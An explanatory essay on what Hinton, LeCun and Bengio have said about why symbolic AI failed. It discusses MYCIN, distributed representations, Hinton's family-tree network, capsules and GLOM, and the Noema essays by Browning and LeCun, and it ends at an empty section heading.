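# What Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have said about symbolic AI's failure

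## What was symbolic AI, and what do the three say went wrong with it?

Symbolic AI is an approach to artificial intelligence that represents knowledge as hand-written symbols and rules and applies the rules to reason. It dominated the field from the 1950s into the 1980s, and many researchers now call it GOFAI, for "good old-fashioned AI". Deep learning, which uses neural networks, displaced it. These networks consist of many layers of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the connections.

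Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Yann LeCun of New York University and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that made deep learning practical. Each has his own account of why symbolic AI failed. Hinton has given his in talks and papers since the 1980s, LeCun in two 2022 essays with the philosopher Jacob Browning, and Bengio in a 2019 lecture on slow, deliberate reasoning. The three also make the arguments they share in two texts they signed together.

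### A rule from MYCIN

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, a program that gives expert-level advice in one narrow field. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the project's own history, divides such a system into a knowledge base, which holds the facts and rules, and an inference engine, which applies them. MYCIN's knowledge base grew to about 500 rules. William van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces one of them, RULE036: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

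MYCIN works backwards from a goal. Suppose the goal is to identify an organism that a laboratory has grown from a patient's blood. The program retrieves every rule that draws a conclusion about identity, including RULE036, and checks the conditions against the facts on file. If the file includes the stain and the shape but nothing about oxygen, finding the missing fact becomes a new goal, and the program tries the rules that could establish it. If they yield nothing, it prints a question for the physician. If the physician doesn't know either, MYCIN ignores RULE036 and goes on to the next rule.

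When all three conditions hold, the rule fires and the program records that the organism is *Bacteroides*, with a certainty of 0.6. Every fact has a certainty between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). To get the certainty of a conclusion, the program multiplies the rule's certainty by the lowest certainty among its conditions. If that lowest value is 0.7, because the physician is only 0.7 sure that the organism is anaerobic, the certainty of *Bacteroides* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

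If someone replaced the word BACTEROIDES with X17 in every rule, the program would draw the same inferences. A symbol in this sense is a discrete token whose meaning lies in its relations to other tokens, not in its own form.

The method worked within its field but failed without warning outside it. According to John McCarthy's *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and on a par with specialists whom the testers asked to work in the same way. Legionnaires' disease became understood only after the program was finished, and a user who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response". Cholera was worse, because MYCIN did have a symbol for the cholera bacterium. When told that a patient had it in the intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably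 kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before the course ended. MYCIN had no rule connecting the infection with the diarrhoea that kills people, and no symbols for illness or death.

McCarthy called such systems "brittle". He granted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea, so the cholera case is evidence of a fault in MYCIN's reasoning more than of a danger to patients. McCarthy himself supported symbolic AI. He had argued since 1958 for programs that reason about everyday matters in formal logic, and he thought the cure for brittleness was to formalise common sense as well. But 26 years after first proposing this, he admitted that it had "proved very difficult".

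Turning what human experts know into written rules and facts is hard and costly, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. At Stanford, a medical expert would state some knowledge in English and a programmer would convert it into code. Van Melle reports that the hard part was getting medical judgement into the form of rules, since the simple format sometimes didn't suit the many aspects of a medical decision. The backward reasoning also confused experts who were new to it. He adds that they soon adapted, and some felt that writing rules had made their own decisions more consistent. A determined team could therefore overcome the bottleneck for one branch of medicine, but nobody has managed to do so for everything an ordinary person knows.

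### The same knowledge as vectors

A neural network stores knowledge without any line of code that corresponds to RULE036. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain how in "Deep learning", a review article in *Nature*, using the example of a network that learns to predict the next word of a text. Each word enters as a list of zeros with a single 1 in it, which, like the token BACTEROIDES, carries no information about what the word means. The first layer turns this list into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the later layers use the vectors of the preceding words to make a prediction. All the numbers are arbitrary at first. But the network is differentiable, meaning that it consists of smooth functions, so after each wrong prediction the training procedure can compute which small changes to the connection strengths would reduce the error. As the network trains on a large body of text, words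 that play similar roles end up with similar vectors. In a network trained on news stories, the vector for Tuesday ends up close to the one for Wednesday, and the vector for Sweden close to the one for Norway.

This is a distributed representation. Each number in the vector can act as a separate feature of the word. No expert chose the features, and one feature serves many words. With *n* features that are either on or off, a network can represent 2ⁿ things, including combinations that never occurred in training. The three describe the connections as holding many "micro-rules", each possibly unreliable, which together make one continuation more likely than another. A network trained on medical records would hold the content of RULE036 in the same way, as a tendency to infer *Bacteroides* from stain, shape and oxygen, mixed in with thousands of other tendencies. Van Melle could add, delete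 or change one rule without much disturbing the rest, and could show the rule to a physician who wanted to know why the program had asked a question, but neither is easy with connection strengths.

The vectors let a network generalise. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, their Turing lecture, observe that if Tuesday and Thursday have very similar vectors, they will have very similar effects on everything downstream. Let Tuesday's vector be *t* and Thursday's be *h* = *t* + *d*, where *d* is a small difference. The next layer multiplies its input by a table of connection strengths *W*, so Thursday produces *Wh* = *Wt* + *Wd*, which is what Tuesday produces plus a small correction. What the network has learned about Tuesday therefore roughly holds for Thursday too, even before it has seen any examples about Thursday. If the two days differ in some respect in the data,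 training can enlarge the correction in that respect.

A rule about TUESDAY, by contrast, does not apply to THURSDAY. Symbolic systems did generalise, often very precisely, when a programmer defined a category such as WEEKDAY and wrote the rule for that, but someone had to think of the category beforehand.

The three have two complaints against symbolic AI, that people had to write the knowledge and that the symbols had no internal structure. Either could be right without the other, and a comparison in the 2015 review helps separate them. Before neural networks took over, the standard statistical models of language counted how often short sequences of words occurred. They learned these counts from data, but they still treated each word as an atom, so they could not apply what they had counted for one phrase to another with a related meaning. With a vocabulary of *V* words there are about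 *Vᴺ* sequences of length *N*. For 10,000 words and sequences of five, that is 10²⁰, far more than any collection of text could cover.

### From 2015 to 2021

In the *Nature* review, the second complaint is the main one. LeCun and colleagues write that representation is central to the debate between the two traditions. In the logical tradition, a symbol's only property is whether it is identical to another symbol, and reasoning requires binding symbols to variables in well-chosen rules. Their main evidence against the need for this is machine translation. One network converts an English sentence into a vector, and a second network produces a French sentence from that vector. This "rather naive" method had quickly become competitive with the best systems of the day, which in their view raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbolic expressions.

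This argument is good but limited. It establishes that nobody has to supply the symbolic expressions, but leaves open whether a trained network builds something equivalent for itself, a possibility their own examples raise. They describe networks with an added memory that learned to sort a list of symbols by priority, and others that answered "where is Frodo now?" after a 15-sentence version of *The Lord of the Rings*. These were toy problems, but of a kind that would normally require symbol manipulation. The review ends with a prediction that major progress will come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning, and a call for new paradigms to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors".

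Six years later Bengio and colleagues drew the contrast again, calling the two paradigms "logic-inspired" and "brain-inspired". The logic-inspired paradigm treats sequential reasoning as the essence of intelligence, and its practitioners design both the symbolic expressions and the rules of inference by hand. In the brain-inspired paradigm, the essence is learning representations, and practitioners design by hand (or evolve) only the rules for changing connection strengths. This paradigm still uses symbols for communication, with the network converting words from outside into vectors. The three also suggest that humans reason primarily by intuitive analogy and that step-by-step logic came much later, though the Tuesday example shows only that vectors make analogies easy to compute.

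Their proposed remedy had not changed since 2015, but their attitude to symbolic AI and to their own programme had. In the closing paragraph of the lecture, they credit symbolic AI with aiming at the right abilities: reasoning, splitting knowledge into pieces that can be recombined step by step, and handling abstract variables, types and instances. They want neural networks that "can do all these things" while still working with vectors, so that the networks can also learn efficiently from large amounts of data, ground concepts in perception and action, and tolerate uncertainty.

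They were also franker about deep learning's faults. It needed far more examples than people do and coped badly when conditions differed from those in training. It did best at what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 tasks, which are fast and intuitive, while work on slow, deliberate System 2 tasks was "still in its infancy". One human ability they wanted to match was systematic generalisation, the handling of new combinations of known concepts. They thought more data and computing power would help a lot but would not fix these faults alone. They were judging the systems of 2021, when GPT-3 was their example of a large language model.

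The three could also point to a better mechanism, attention, which is the core of the transformer networks behind modern language models. For each input, attention computes which vectors to combine and in what proportion. A network with attention can operate on sets and graphs, the kind of structured objects that symbolic programs had always handled. The three now also asked openly how designers might build in more inductive biases, which are assumptions that make a learning system prefer some solutions to others.

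### Two claims about failure

"Symbolic AI failed" can mean either that hand-written knowledge failed as a route to general intelligence or that symbolic methods failed altogether. The evidence for the first claim is strong, and some of the best of it comes from defenders of symbolic methods. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus defend logic and argue against the view that scaling up networks is enough, and Marcus is among deep learning's best-known critics. Yet they concede that the logical programme ran into severe trouble. In almost every application the written knowledge is incomplete, few assertions are true without exception, and a purely logical system cannot cope with raw sensory data. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ forms. They write that a purely expert-driven approach to such data is "unlikely to succeed" unless it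 leaves most of the work to neural networks.

The result of the 2012 ImageNet competition, often cited in support of the first claim, is weaker evidence than it looks. A deep network almost halved the error rate in recognising a thousand kinds of object, and computer vision researchers soon gave up their hand-engineered methods. But those methods mostly fed hand-designed image features into statistical classifiers, and were not rule systems like MYCIN. The result is therefore evidence against hand design in perception, but provides little evidence about logic.

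The second claim is false on any broad reading of "symbolic". *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of attempts to combine the two traditions, notes that the word in its general sense covers all explicit symbol manipulation, including graph algorithms and the rewriting of formulas, though many people use it only for methods based on formal logic. Compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, manipulate symbols by rule. So do planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical proof. As far as MYCIN's historians could tell, the AI pioneer Allen Newell brought rules of the form MYCIN used into the field after seeing their power in Robert Floyd's work on formal languages and compilers.

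The same device succeeded in compilers but stalled in expert systems, most likely because of the bottleneck. People invented programming languages and formal logic and wrote down all the rules as they did so, so there is no expert to interview and no case, like the cholera patient, that the rules don't cover.

Symbolic tools have since come back in hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Belle and Marcus cite language models that run their calculations through a code interpreter, and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad mathematics in which a language model feeds a search for proofs and the proof checker Lean verifies them. They think these systems show that logic supplies what networks lack, above all guarantees that an answer respects known constraints. Some of their evidence that language models reason unreliably dates from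 2022 and describes long-obsolete models, but their point about guarantees does not depend on that evidence, since a proof checker is useful however good the prover is.

An advocate of deep learning can accept all this. A mathematician can rely on a proof checker without thinking in formal proofs, and the two joint texts are mainly about the thinking itself. The 2015 call to replace rule-based manipulation of symbols comes close to the second claim if it applies to all of computing, but it is a different and more defensible claim if it applies only to how an intelligent system should represent information and reason.

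### Four places where structure can sit

Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church", and that breadth can cause confusion. They consider even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, neurosymbolic in spirit because its designers built geometric constraints into a network. By that standard, LeCun's image-recognition networks might qualify too. It is clearer to ask where a system's explicit structure is (the objects, variables, modules or rules that someone can point to) and who put it there, which gives four possibilities.

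1. Knowledge written by hand. RULE036 is an example: a person states a fact about the world and the machine applies it.
2. An architecture designed by hand. In a convolutional network, the type that LeCun developed for images, the designer makes units at different positions share the same connection strengths, because a pattern that turns up in one part of a picture could turn up in any other. This is an inductive bias. It contains no fact about cats or bacteria.
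3. Symbol use learned by the network. The neural Turing machines of the 2015 review, networks with a tape-like memory that learned to sort, belong here, as do transformers that other researchers trained to solve integrals in symbolic form. Nobody wrote the procedure. Whether such a network really manipulates symbols, or does something else with the same results, is in dispute.
4. Symbolic tools outside the network, such as Lean or a code interpreter. The rules are explicit and exact, and the network only has to use them well.

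Some systems combine symbolic AI with neural networks. Engineers can turn a logical formula into a penalty during training, which builds hand-written knowledge into the network's connection strengths, though Belle and Marcus warn that the trained network may not satisfy the formula.

In their joint texts, the three reject the first of the four as the basis of intelligence and use the second freely. In the closing paragraph of their 2021 paper, they hope for roughly the third. Bengio and colleagues only hint at the fourth, when they suggest AlphaGo as a model for how fast intuition might guide slow reasoning. In AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, neural networks steer a tree search that programmers wrote by hand.

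## Why does Hinton reject symbols as the medium of thought?

Hinton thinks symbols are for communication. The words people hear and say are strings of symbols, but in his view the thinking in between consists of large patterns of neural activity, or vectors, acting on one another. He has argued this since the 1980s and still cites an experiment from 1986, though his best-known remarks are more recent and blunter.

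### From the aether to petrol engines

In March 2015 Hinton gave a talk called "Aetherial Symbols" at a Stanford symposium on combining symbolic and neural approaches. The title refers to the aether of nineteenth-century physics. Physicists knew that light was a wave and assumed that a wave needs a medium, so they concluded that space must contain one, although nobody had detected it. Hinton thinks symbolic AI made the same kind of mistake. Words go into the mind and words come out, so its founders concluded that thoughts must consist of something like words, although vectors in between would be just as compatible with the input and output.

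Doug Lenat and Michael Witbrock disagreed at the symposium. They came from Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense in logical form. According to Cyc's *Doug Lenat and Michael Whitbrock Speak at Stanford AI Symposium*, they called explicit reasoning "the super-power of human beings" and wanted researchers to scale it up as they had neural networks.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides from about 2017, Hinton argues that we refer to a thought by a string of symbols that causes it, or that it causes, but that the thought itself is quite different from this way of referring to it. (A postal address picks out a house without resembling one.) His main evidence, as in the 2015 *Nature* review, is machine translation. He adds that the task looks ideal for symbolic AI, since its input and output are both symbols and linguists already know many of the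 rules. In his Turing Award lecture, transcribed in *Hinton, Turing Award 2018 Final Nail in The Coffin*, he said that neural networks' success at translation finished off symbolic AI.

The evidence against symbols is weaker than Hinton's comparison with the aether suggests. Neural translation mostly displaced systems that relied on phrase statistics, which had already replaced linguists' rules. Physicists gave up the aether because experiments failed to find the Earth's motion through it and because Einstein's theory didn't need it. Translation networks are like Einstein's theory in that they show a system can work without hand-written symbolic expressions. But Hinton has no equivalent of the failed experiments, since nobody has run a decisive search for symbols in the brain and failed to find them.

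According to a 2022 essay by Gary Marcus in *Nautilus*, Hinton later warned European Union leaders against spending more on symbolic methods. He compared people who wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems to people who want to keep petrol engines when electric ones exist. The comparison works only if neural and symbolic systems do the same job. That may be true of them as theories of thought, but a neural network and a proof checker do different jobs.

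In November 2020 Hinton told *MIT Technology Review* that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything", though he expected this to take several conceptual breakthroughs, particularly in getting vectors to reason. In January 2023, in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he described words as "just pointers to these big vectors of activity". He gave the example of someone asking ChatGPT to write about a sock lost in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence. It wrote that all socks are endowed with certain inalienable rights by their manufacturer. Hinton credits this to sensible vectors for socks, manufacturers and God. A manufacturer resembles God mainly in being a maker, so the vectors must capture relations as well as resemblance. Hinton had been working on that problem since the 1980s.

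### Two families and 104 facts

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. In the English tree, Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte, and in the same position in the Italian tree, Lucia and Marco have Alfonso and Sophia. The trees contain twelve relationships, such as father and niece, and yield 104 facts like "Colin has mother Victoria". A question with two right answers, such as who Colin's aunts are, counts as one fact.

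The network takes a person and a relationship and has to produce the related person. It has 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships. Each person or relationship enters as a bare token, a single active unit, like the words in the 2015 review. The 24 units feed a group of six, and the 12 feed another group of six. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each person. All 576 connections start with small random strengths.

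The training procedure, back-propagation, works backwards from the output to compute the changes to the connection strengths. The error *E* is half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs. In the simplest version, each strength *w* changes by −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, where ε sets the size of the step.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and held back four. He did this twice from different random starts. The network got all four held-out facts right the first time and three the second. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), the more famous account, mentions only the perfect score. Eight test answers are not much data, but the network could not have got seven right by simple association. The person in each test question had never appeared with the right answer in training and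 had appeared with other answers, so direct correlations favoured wrong answers.

The six units for people are partly readable. One mainly separates English from Italian. Another encodes generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encodes the branch of the family. The network learned these features without being given them. Most of the units ignore nationality, so Colin's vector is very similar to Alfonso's, and what the network learns about one family tends to carry over to the other. No unit encodes the person's sex, probably because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is a woman). In an interview with Andrew Ng, *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, Hinton recalls that he suspected the psychologist Stuart Sutherland would referee the *Nature* paper and explained the features to him at length, and that Sutherland was very impressed.

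A symbolic programmer would write a rule instead:

mother(*x*, *y*) and husband(*y*, *z*) → father(*x*, *z*)

With Colin as *x*, the rule finds Victoria, then her husband James, and concludes that James is Colin's father. The network combines features of Colin with features of the relationship to get features of the answer, then picks the person who best fits them, without ever looking up Victoria. Hinton calls each step of combining features a micro-inference. In his example, if the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, the second person is old too.

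For this task the rule is better. It is exact and works for any family, while the network cannot name anyone outside its 24 people. A person doesn't have to write the rule, either. In 1990 J. Ross Quinlan's program FOIL learned logical definitions of the relationships from the same family trees. Features have the advantage in domains where most regularities have exceptions and nobody knows in advance which categories matter. The family trees are too regular to test that, but they do show that a network can invent useful categories.

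### Two theories of meaning

Hinton's 1986 paper opens with two theories of what a concept is. On the structuralist theory, a concept is defined by its relationships to other concepts, which is how a symbol gets its meaning. On the componential theory, a concept is a set of features. Features explain why some concepts are similar, but Hinton admitted that componential theories explained little about structured reasoning.

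He says the network unites the two. Its training data are purely relational, since they contain nothing about Colin except the facts he occurs in. Training turns these relationships into features, and the features then reproduce the relationships and generate some that were not in the training data. In a July 2025 lecture in Shanghai, he presented this small network as an ancestor of today's large language models.

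The union is real but unequal. The network doesn't store relationships. It computes each one when queried, and it can't represent a fact about relationships, such as that "husband" is the inverse of "wife". Sutskever and Hinton (2008), in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationship*, returned to the family trees to add this ability. They represented both people and relationships as matrices (tables of numbers) and applied a relationship to a person by multiplying the two. Their system could learn that 2 and 5 are related by +3, and also that +3 and −3 are inverses. This way, "mother's husband" can be one operation followed by another, which is much closer to the symbolic rule.

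### Did reasoning come first?

Hinton also explains symbolic AI's failure historically. In Mounk's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview published after Hinton's 2024 Nobel Prize, he says that symbolic researchers started with deliberate reasoning because it is distinctively human. He thinks they should have started with perception, intuition and motor control, which other animals also have, and moved on to reasoning later. He says Alan Turing and John von Neumann were early supporters of the better approach, but both died young (Turing in 1954 at 41, von Neumann in 1957 at 53).

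The charge about priorities fits McCarthy's logic programme and MYCIN, which received its facts through a keyboard. It is less fair to the field as a whole. Hinton himself said in his Turing Award lecture that people had spent 50 years trying to get symbolic AI to describe images. Their failure at perception supports his case against hand-written programs better than neglect of it would.

The early deaths of Turing and von Neumann probably explain little. Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence proposed a "child machine" that would learn from rewards and punishments, but it also considered building in a complete system of logical inference, and it recommended trying both abstract tasks like chess and teaching through sense organs. Frank Rosenblatt also championed neural networks in the 1960s and trained simple ones to recognise patterns. Hinton's lecture offers a better explanation. Back-propagation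 was available in the 1980s but was disappointing, and he thinks the deciding factor later on was computing power, together with large labelled datasets. Turing and von Neumann could hardly have supplied either in 1960. Symbolic AI wasn't always the rival, either. According to Hinton's slides, neural networks lost in the 1990s to other machine learning methods, which did better on modest datasets.

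Hinton conceded to Mounk that the logical approach "could have worked, but it did not work very well." He had made a stronger claim in the Turing Award lecture, where he called reasoning with bare symbols and rules "just hopeless" because there is no meaning in them. The aether comparison requires only the milder claim, since the aether was a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. The stronger claim seems to conflict with the family trees example, where the inputs are bare tokens and the network learns its features only from the relationships among them. Hinton can reply that the meaning is in the learned vectors. But then his objection would apply only to systems whose symbols stay bare, and a symbolic system that learned rich descriptions for its symbols might escape it.

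### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The most influential objection to his view came in 1988 from Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. (Connectionism is an older name for the neural network approach.) They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts are structures of symbols, because both thoughts combine the same parts in the same way. If a thought is just a pattern of activity, a network could have one pattern and lack the other. *Systematicity redux* puts the objection as a dilemma. If connectionists cannot explain why thought is systematic in this way, their theory is inadequate. If they explain it by building a symbol system out of neurons, they have described how to implement the symbolic theory, not an alternative to it.

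The family-tree network is vulnerable to this. It represents James as a pattern in one set of units when he is the subject of a question and in another set when he is the answer, and nothing in the design links the two. It also can't answer whose mother Victoria is, because it only fills in the last term of a fact. Hinton would have preferred a network that could complete a fact from any two terms, but it would have been bigger and slower to train.

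Hinton had seen the deeper problem by 1986, two years before Fodor and Pylyshyn published. If a system represents John with one pattern in "John hit Mary" and another in "Mary divorced John", it needs a way to identify both as John. He proposed a single standard pattern for each concept and a mechanism for translating between it and the patterns for particular roles. He had already shown how to implement this in 1981. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, therefore object that Fodor and Pylyshyn were wrong to assume that connectionists did without structured representations, since connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build them.

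### Symbols with something inside

Hinton (1988), in *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, defines a symbol as a small representation of an object that gives access to a fuller one. The definition came out of conversations with Allen Newell. A computer's memory addresses are an example. Because they are small, several fit into a larger structure, and each leads to a structure of its own. But an address normally contains no information about what is stored there. Hinton wanted patterns that gave the same access and also contained information about what they led to, which he called reduced descriptions. He concluded that patterns in a network need "the double life that is characteristic of symbols".

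Hinton gives the example "Bill was annoyed that John disliked Mary". Some units describe the whole situation, and others hold reduced descriptions of what fills each role in it, including John's dislike of Mary. To think about the dislike, the network expands that reduced description to fill the whole network, so the connections that dealt with Bill's annoyance now deal with John's dislike. To return to Bill's annoyance, the network needs a record of its earlier state. Hinton suggests that temporary connection strengths, which soon fade, are one way to store it. He reports that in his unpublished simulations from 1973, such strengths allowed a network to call a procedure from within that same procedure and then return to the unfinished call.

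Programmers do this with a stack, a standard symbolic device. Hinton also spoke about fast associative memory at the 2015 symposium, according to an attendee's notes, *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Integrating Symbolic and Neural Approaches* (2016). Marcus, who spoke there too, recalls in his *Nautilus* essay that he thought the proposal looked like a neural version of a stack, and that Hinton would not discuss it.

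Hinton replies more fully to the dilemma in his 1990 paper "Mapping part-whole hierarchies into connectionist networks", which *Inference and reasoning* (2016) quotes at length. In intuitive inference, a network receives the premises and settles once into a stable state that contains the conclusion. Rational inference takes several settlings, and between them the network changes which things in the world its units stand for, as in the move from Bill to John. Hinton compares this to multiplication on a computer. Dedicated hardware can multiply two 32-bit numbers in a single instruction but may fail on 33-bit numbers, which need a slower program of many steps. People do far more work in each step than computers do, and with practice they can turn a sequence of steps into a single one.

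If the same descriptions can fill either role, a network that can represent one of the two thoughts about John and the girl has the descriptions it needs to represent the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reasonably say that, in how it gets access to fuller descriptions, this is their symbol system built from neurons. The substantive difference is that Hinton's network makes most inferences directly from the reduced descriptions and needs to follow one to its fuller version only a few times a second. In a conventional program, the address itself contributes nothing to the inference, and the program has to follow it to get any information. In 1988, Hinton left open how the network would choose what to attend to next.

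### Capsules and GLOM

Hinton later applied the same ideas to vision. In *Taking Inverse Graphics Seriously* (2013), he called convolutional networks "doomed" even though they were the best at recognising objects, partly because they discard the exact spatial relations between parts such as a nose and a mouth. His alternative, explained in *How to force unsupervised neural networks to discover the right representation*, gives every part and every whole its own coordinate frame. If the matrix *P* describes the position and orientation of a nose relative to the viewer, and *T* describes how a face sits relative to its nose, then *PT* predicts where the face is. If the viewer moves, *P* becomes *VP* and the prediction becomes *VPT*, but *T* stays the same. A network that stores *T* in its connections can therefore recognise the arrangement from a new angle. If the predictions from the nose and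 the mouth agree, a face is probably present. In a series of papers that began in 2011, Hinton built this into capsules, groups of neurons that each represent one kind of part and its pose.

Capsules did not solve the problem of representing a different parse tree for every image. A parse tree divides a scene into objects and the objects into parts. A symbolic program sets aside memory for each new node in the tree, but, as Hinton notes in his *Stanford CS25* lecture, a neural network cannot assign neurons to nodes as it runs.

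His solution is GLOM, which he published in 2021. It divides an image into small patches and gives every patch a vector for each of several levels, such as part, object and scene. The vectors change repeatedly to become more consistent with the levels above and below them and with similar vectors nearby. In a picture of a face, all the patches on the nose should settle on one part vector, and those on the mouth on another. At the object level, the nose and mouth patches should share one face vector. These islands of identical vectors are the nodes of the tree, and the nose island lies inside the face island.

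In lecture slides titled *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, Hinton called GLOM an "imaginary vision system" because he had proposed it before anyone had built it. In 2022, Laura Culp, Sara Sabour and Hinton tested a highly simplified version and found that it formed the islands when trained with supervision. This result supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it can parse ordinary photographs.

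These designs contain a good deal of explicit structure, though no hand-written facts about noses. Hinton himself built in the division into wholes and parts, and in capsules he also built in the coordinate frames. He defends both as features of human perception. In the Turing Award lecture, he said that in the biological paradigm all the structure in the vectors would come from data. He admitted that this was a caricature, and it does not describe his own work.

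GLOM avoids pointers because it uses location instead. To get from a face to its nose, the system looks at a lower level in the same place. This suits pictures, where a part lies within its whole. It is harder to see what could replace pointers for Bill's annoyance, which has John's dislike of Mary as a part but no location in an image.

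## Why do LeCun and Browning think symbol manipulation can be learned?

LeCun, who is less concerned than Hinton with what thoughts consist of, asks whether engineers have to build symbol manipulation into a machine or whether a network can learn it from experience. He and Jacob Browning, a philosopher in New York University's computer science department, gave their answer in two essays for the magazine *Noema* in 2022, when LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist.

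### The June essay

In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (June 2022), Browning and LeCun list obstacles that critics had expected to stop neural networks. In the 1960s the networks couldn't compute non-linear functions. Later they were hard to train, then short of data and computing power, then dependent on hand-labelled examples. Researchers overcame each of these obstacles, and in 2022 critics pointed to symbol manipulation, which requires exact steps in the right order. For example, (3−2)−1 is 0, but 3−(2−1) is 2. A network that averaged the two answers would give 1, which is wrong for both.

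Symbolic AI handles such sums easily. In LeCun and Browning's account, it failed on less tidy problems because, besides the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, it "proved impossible" to write a rule for every pattern or to define symbols for vague concepts. For example, nobody can list the properties that make something a chair. A neural network instead learns to place images of chairs near one another, and recognises a new chair by its closeness to them.

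Gary Marcus recommends combining the two methods because each is good at what the other does badly. Browning and LeCun take him to mean putting a hand-built symbolic module on top of a neural network, and they object to this for two reasons.

One problem with a built-in module for symbol manipulation is that it is not differentiable. Suppose a network reads a handwritten sum and passes the digits to a calculator, and it misreads a 3 as an 8. Training requires calculating how the error would change if each connection strength *w* changed slightly. But after a slight change the network still reads an 8, so the calculator gives the same answer and the error stays the same. So ∂*E*/∂*w* = 0 for every connection that feeds the calculator, and the network can't learn from its mistake.

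They also object that the module would be a bottleneck. All reasoning would have to pass through it in a form its designers chose, so the network could no longer find solutions cleverer than the designers' own.

The first objection is a real difficulty, but engineers can get around it by letting the network try many answers and making the ones that the calculator confirms more probable. If the network gives answer *y* the probability *p*(*y*), and *R*(*y*) is the reward for that answer, then the average reward changes with *w* at a rate equal to the average of *R*(*y*) × ∂log *p*(*y*)/∂*w*. This formula contains a derivative of the network's probabilities but none of the calculator, so the calculator can be discrete. Learning is slower, though, because a reward doesn't show how to correct a wrong answer.

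Browning and LeCun argue that if people learn to manipulate symbols, a machine with good enough general learning might too. They draw on a dispute over whether people are born with this ability. Nativists such as Marcus think that much of the mind's structure is innate, probably including a capacity for symbol manipulation from which words and numerals derive. Empiricists think our ancestors had general abilities to learn, predict and simulate, and invented symbols over the last two million years to coordinate what they did together. On this view, the inner monologue comes from talking to others, and mental arithmetic from doing arithmetic outside the head.

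The evolutionary story is speculative, and Browning and LeCun admit that success in AI would only partly vindicate either side. Their direct evidence was GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, which showed some logical and mathematical ability, but not reliably. The image generator DALL-E had similar trouble. Asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel. These results are a partial success to anyone who thinks symbolic reasoning comes in degrees, but Browning and LeCun say that Marcus sees no success in them because he treats it as all or nothing.

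LeCun and Browning concede that everyone in deep learning regards symbol manipulation as "a necessary feature for creating human-like AI". But they write that the goal is for a machine to use symbols in the right way, whether or not it manipulates symbols internally.

### The August essay

In the summer of 2022, a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, declared LaMDA a person. Browning and LeCun replied in *AI and the limits of language* (August 2022) that a system that learns from language alone will never approximate human intelligence. They argued that every way of representing the world leaves something out. Language is good at describing discrete objects, their properties and their relations, but poor at describing irregular shapes, the workings of a complex mechanism or the movements needed to surf a wave. Pictures have the opposite weakness. For example, no picture can show "Either Picasso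 or Twombly".

People can communicate through such a narrow channel because they already know the world the words describe. Anyone who knows the usual sizes of boxes and ink pens will take the pen in "the box was in the pen" to be a playpen. A language model can draw only on other text. LeCun and Browning grant that it gains some genuine understanding that way, but call this understanding shallow, like that of a student who has mastered the jargon but can't do the lab work.

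They think symbolic AI rested on the same mistake. On a common view in twentieth-century philosophy, knowing something means having the right sentence and grasping its logical connections with other sentences. Symbolic researchers built databases of true sentences, connected them by hand, and counted a machine as intelligent if it produced the right sentence at the right time. This explanation goes further than the complaints about hand-written knowledge and bare symbols because, if it is correct, even a complete database that took no work to build would have left out much of what people know.

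It fits Cyc and robotics better than MYCIN. MYCIN's advice on cholera left out the fact that the diarrhoea kills, which can be put in one sentence and is in any textbook.

LeCun and Browning's two essays are mostly compatible, though they seem to conflict over language models, which are promising evidence in June and a dead end in August. The June essay is about how a system acquires an ability, and the August essay is about what it learns from. Already in June, LeCun and Browning wanted networks to learn from more than text and to build a predictive model of the world. One August example is harder to reconcile with the June essay. They write that a language model can explain long division without being able to perform it. But long division is done with marks on paper and doesn't require a body, so the failure must come from the learner rather than the limits of language, and in June they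 had called failures of that kind hurdles.

### Marcus's reply

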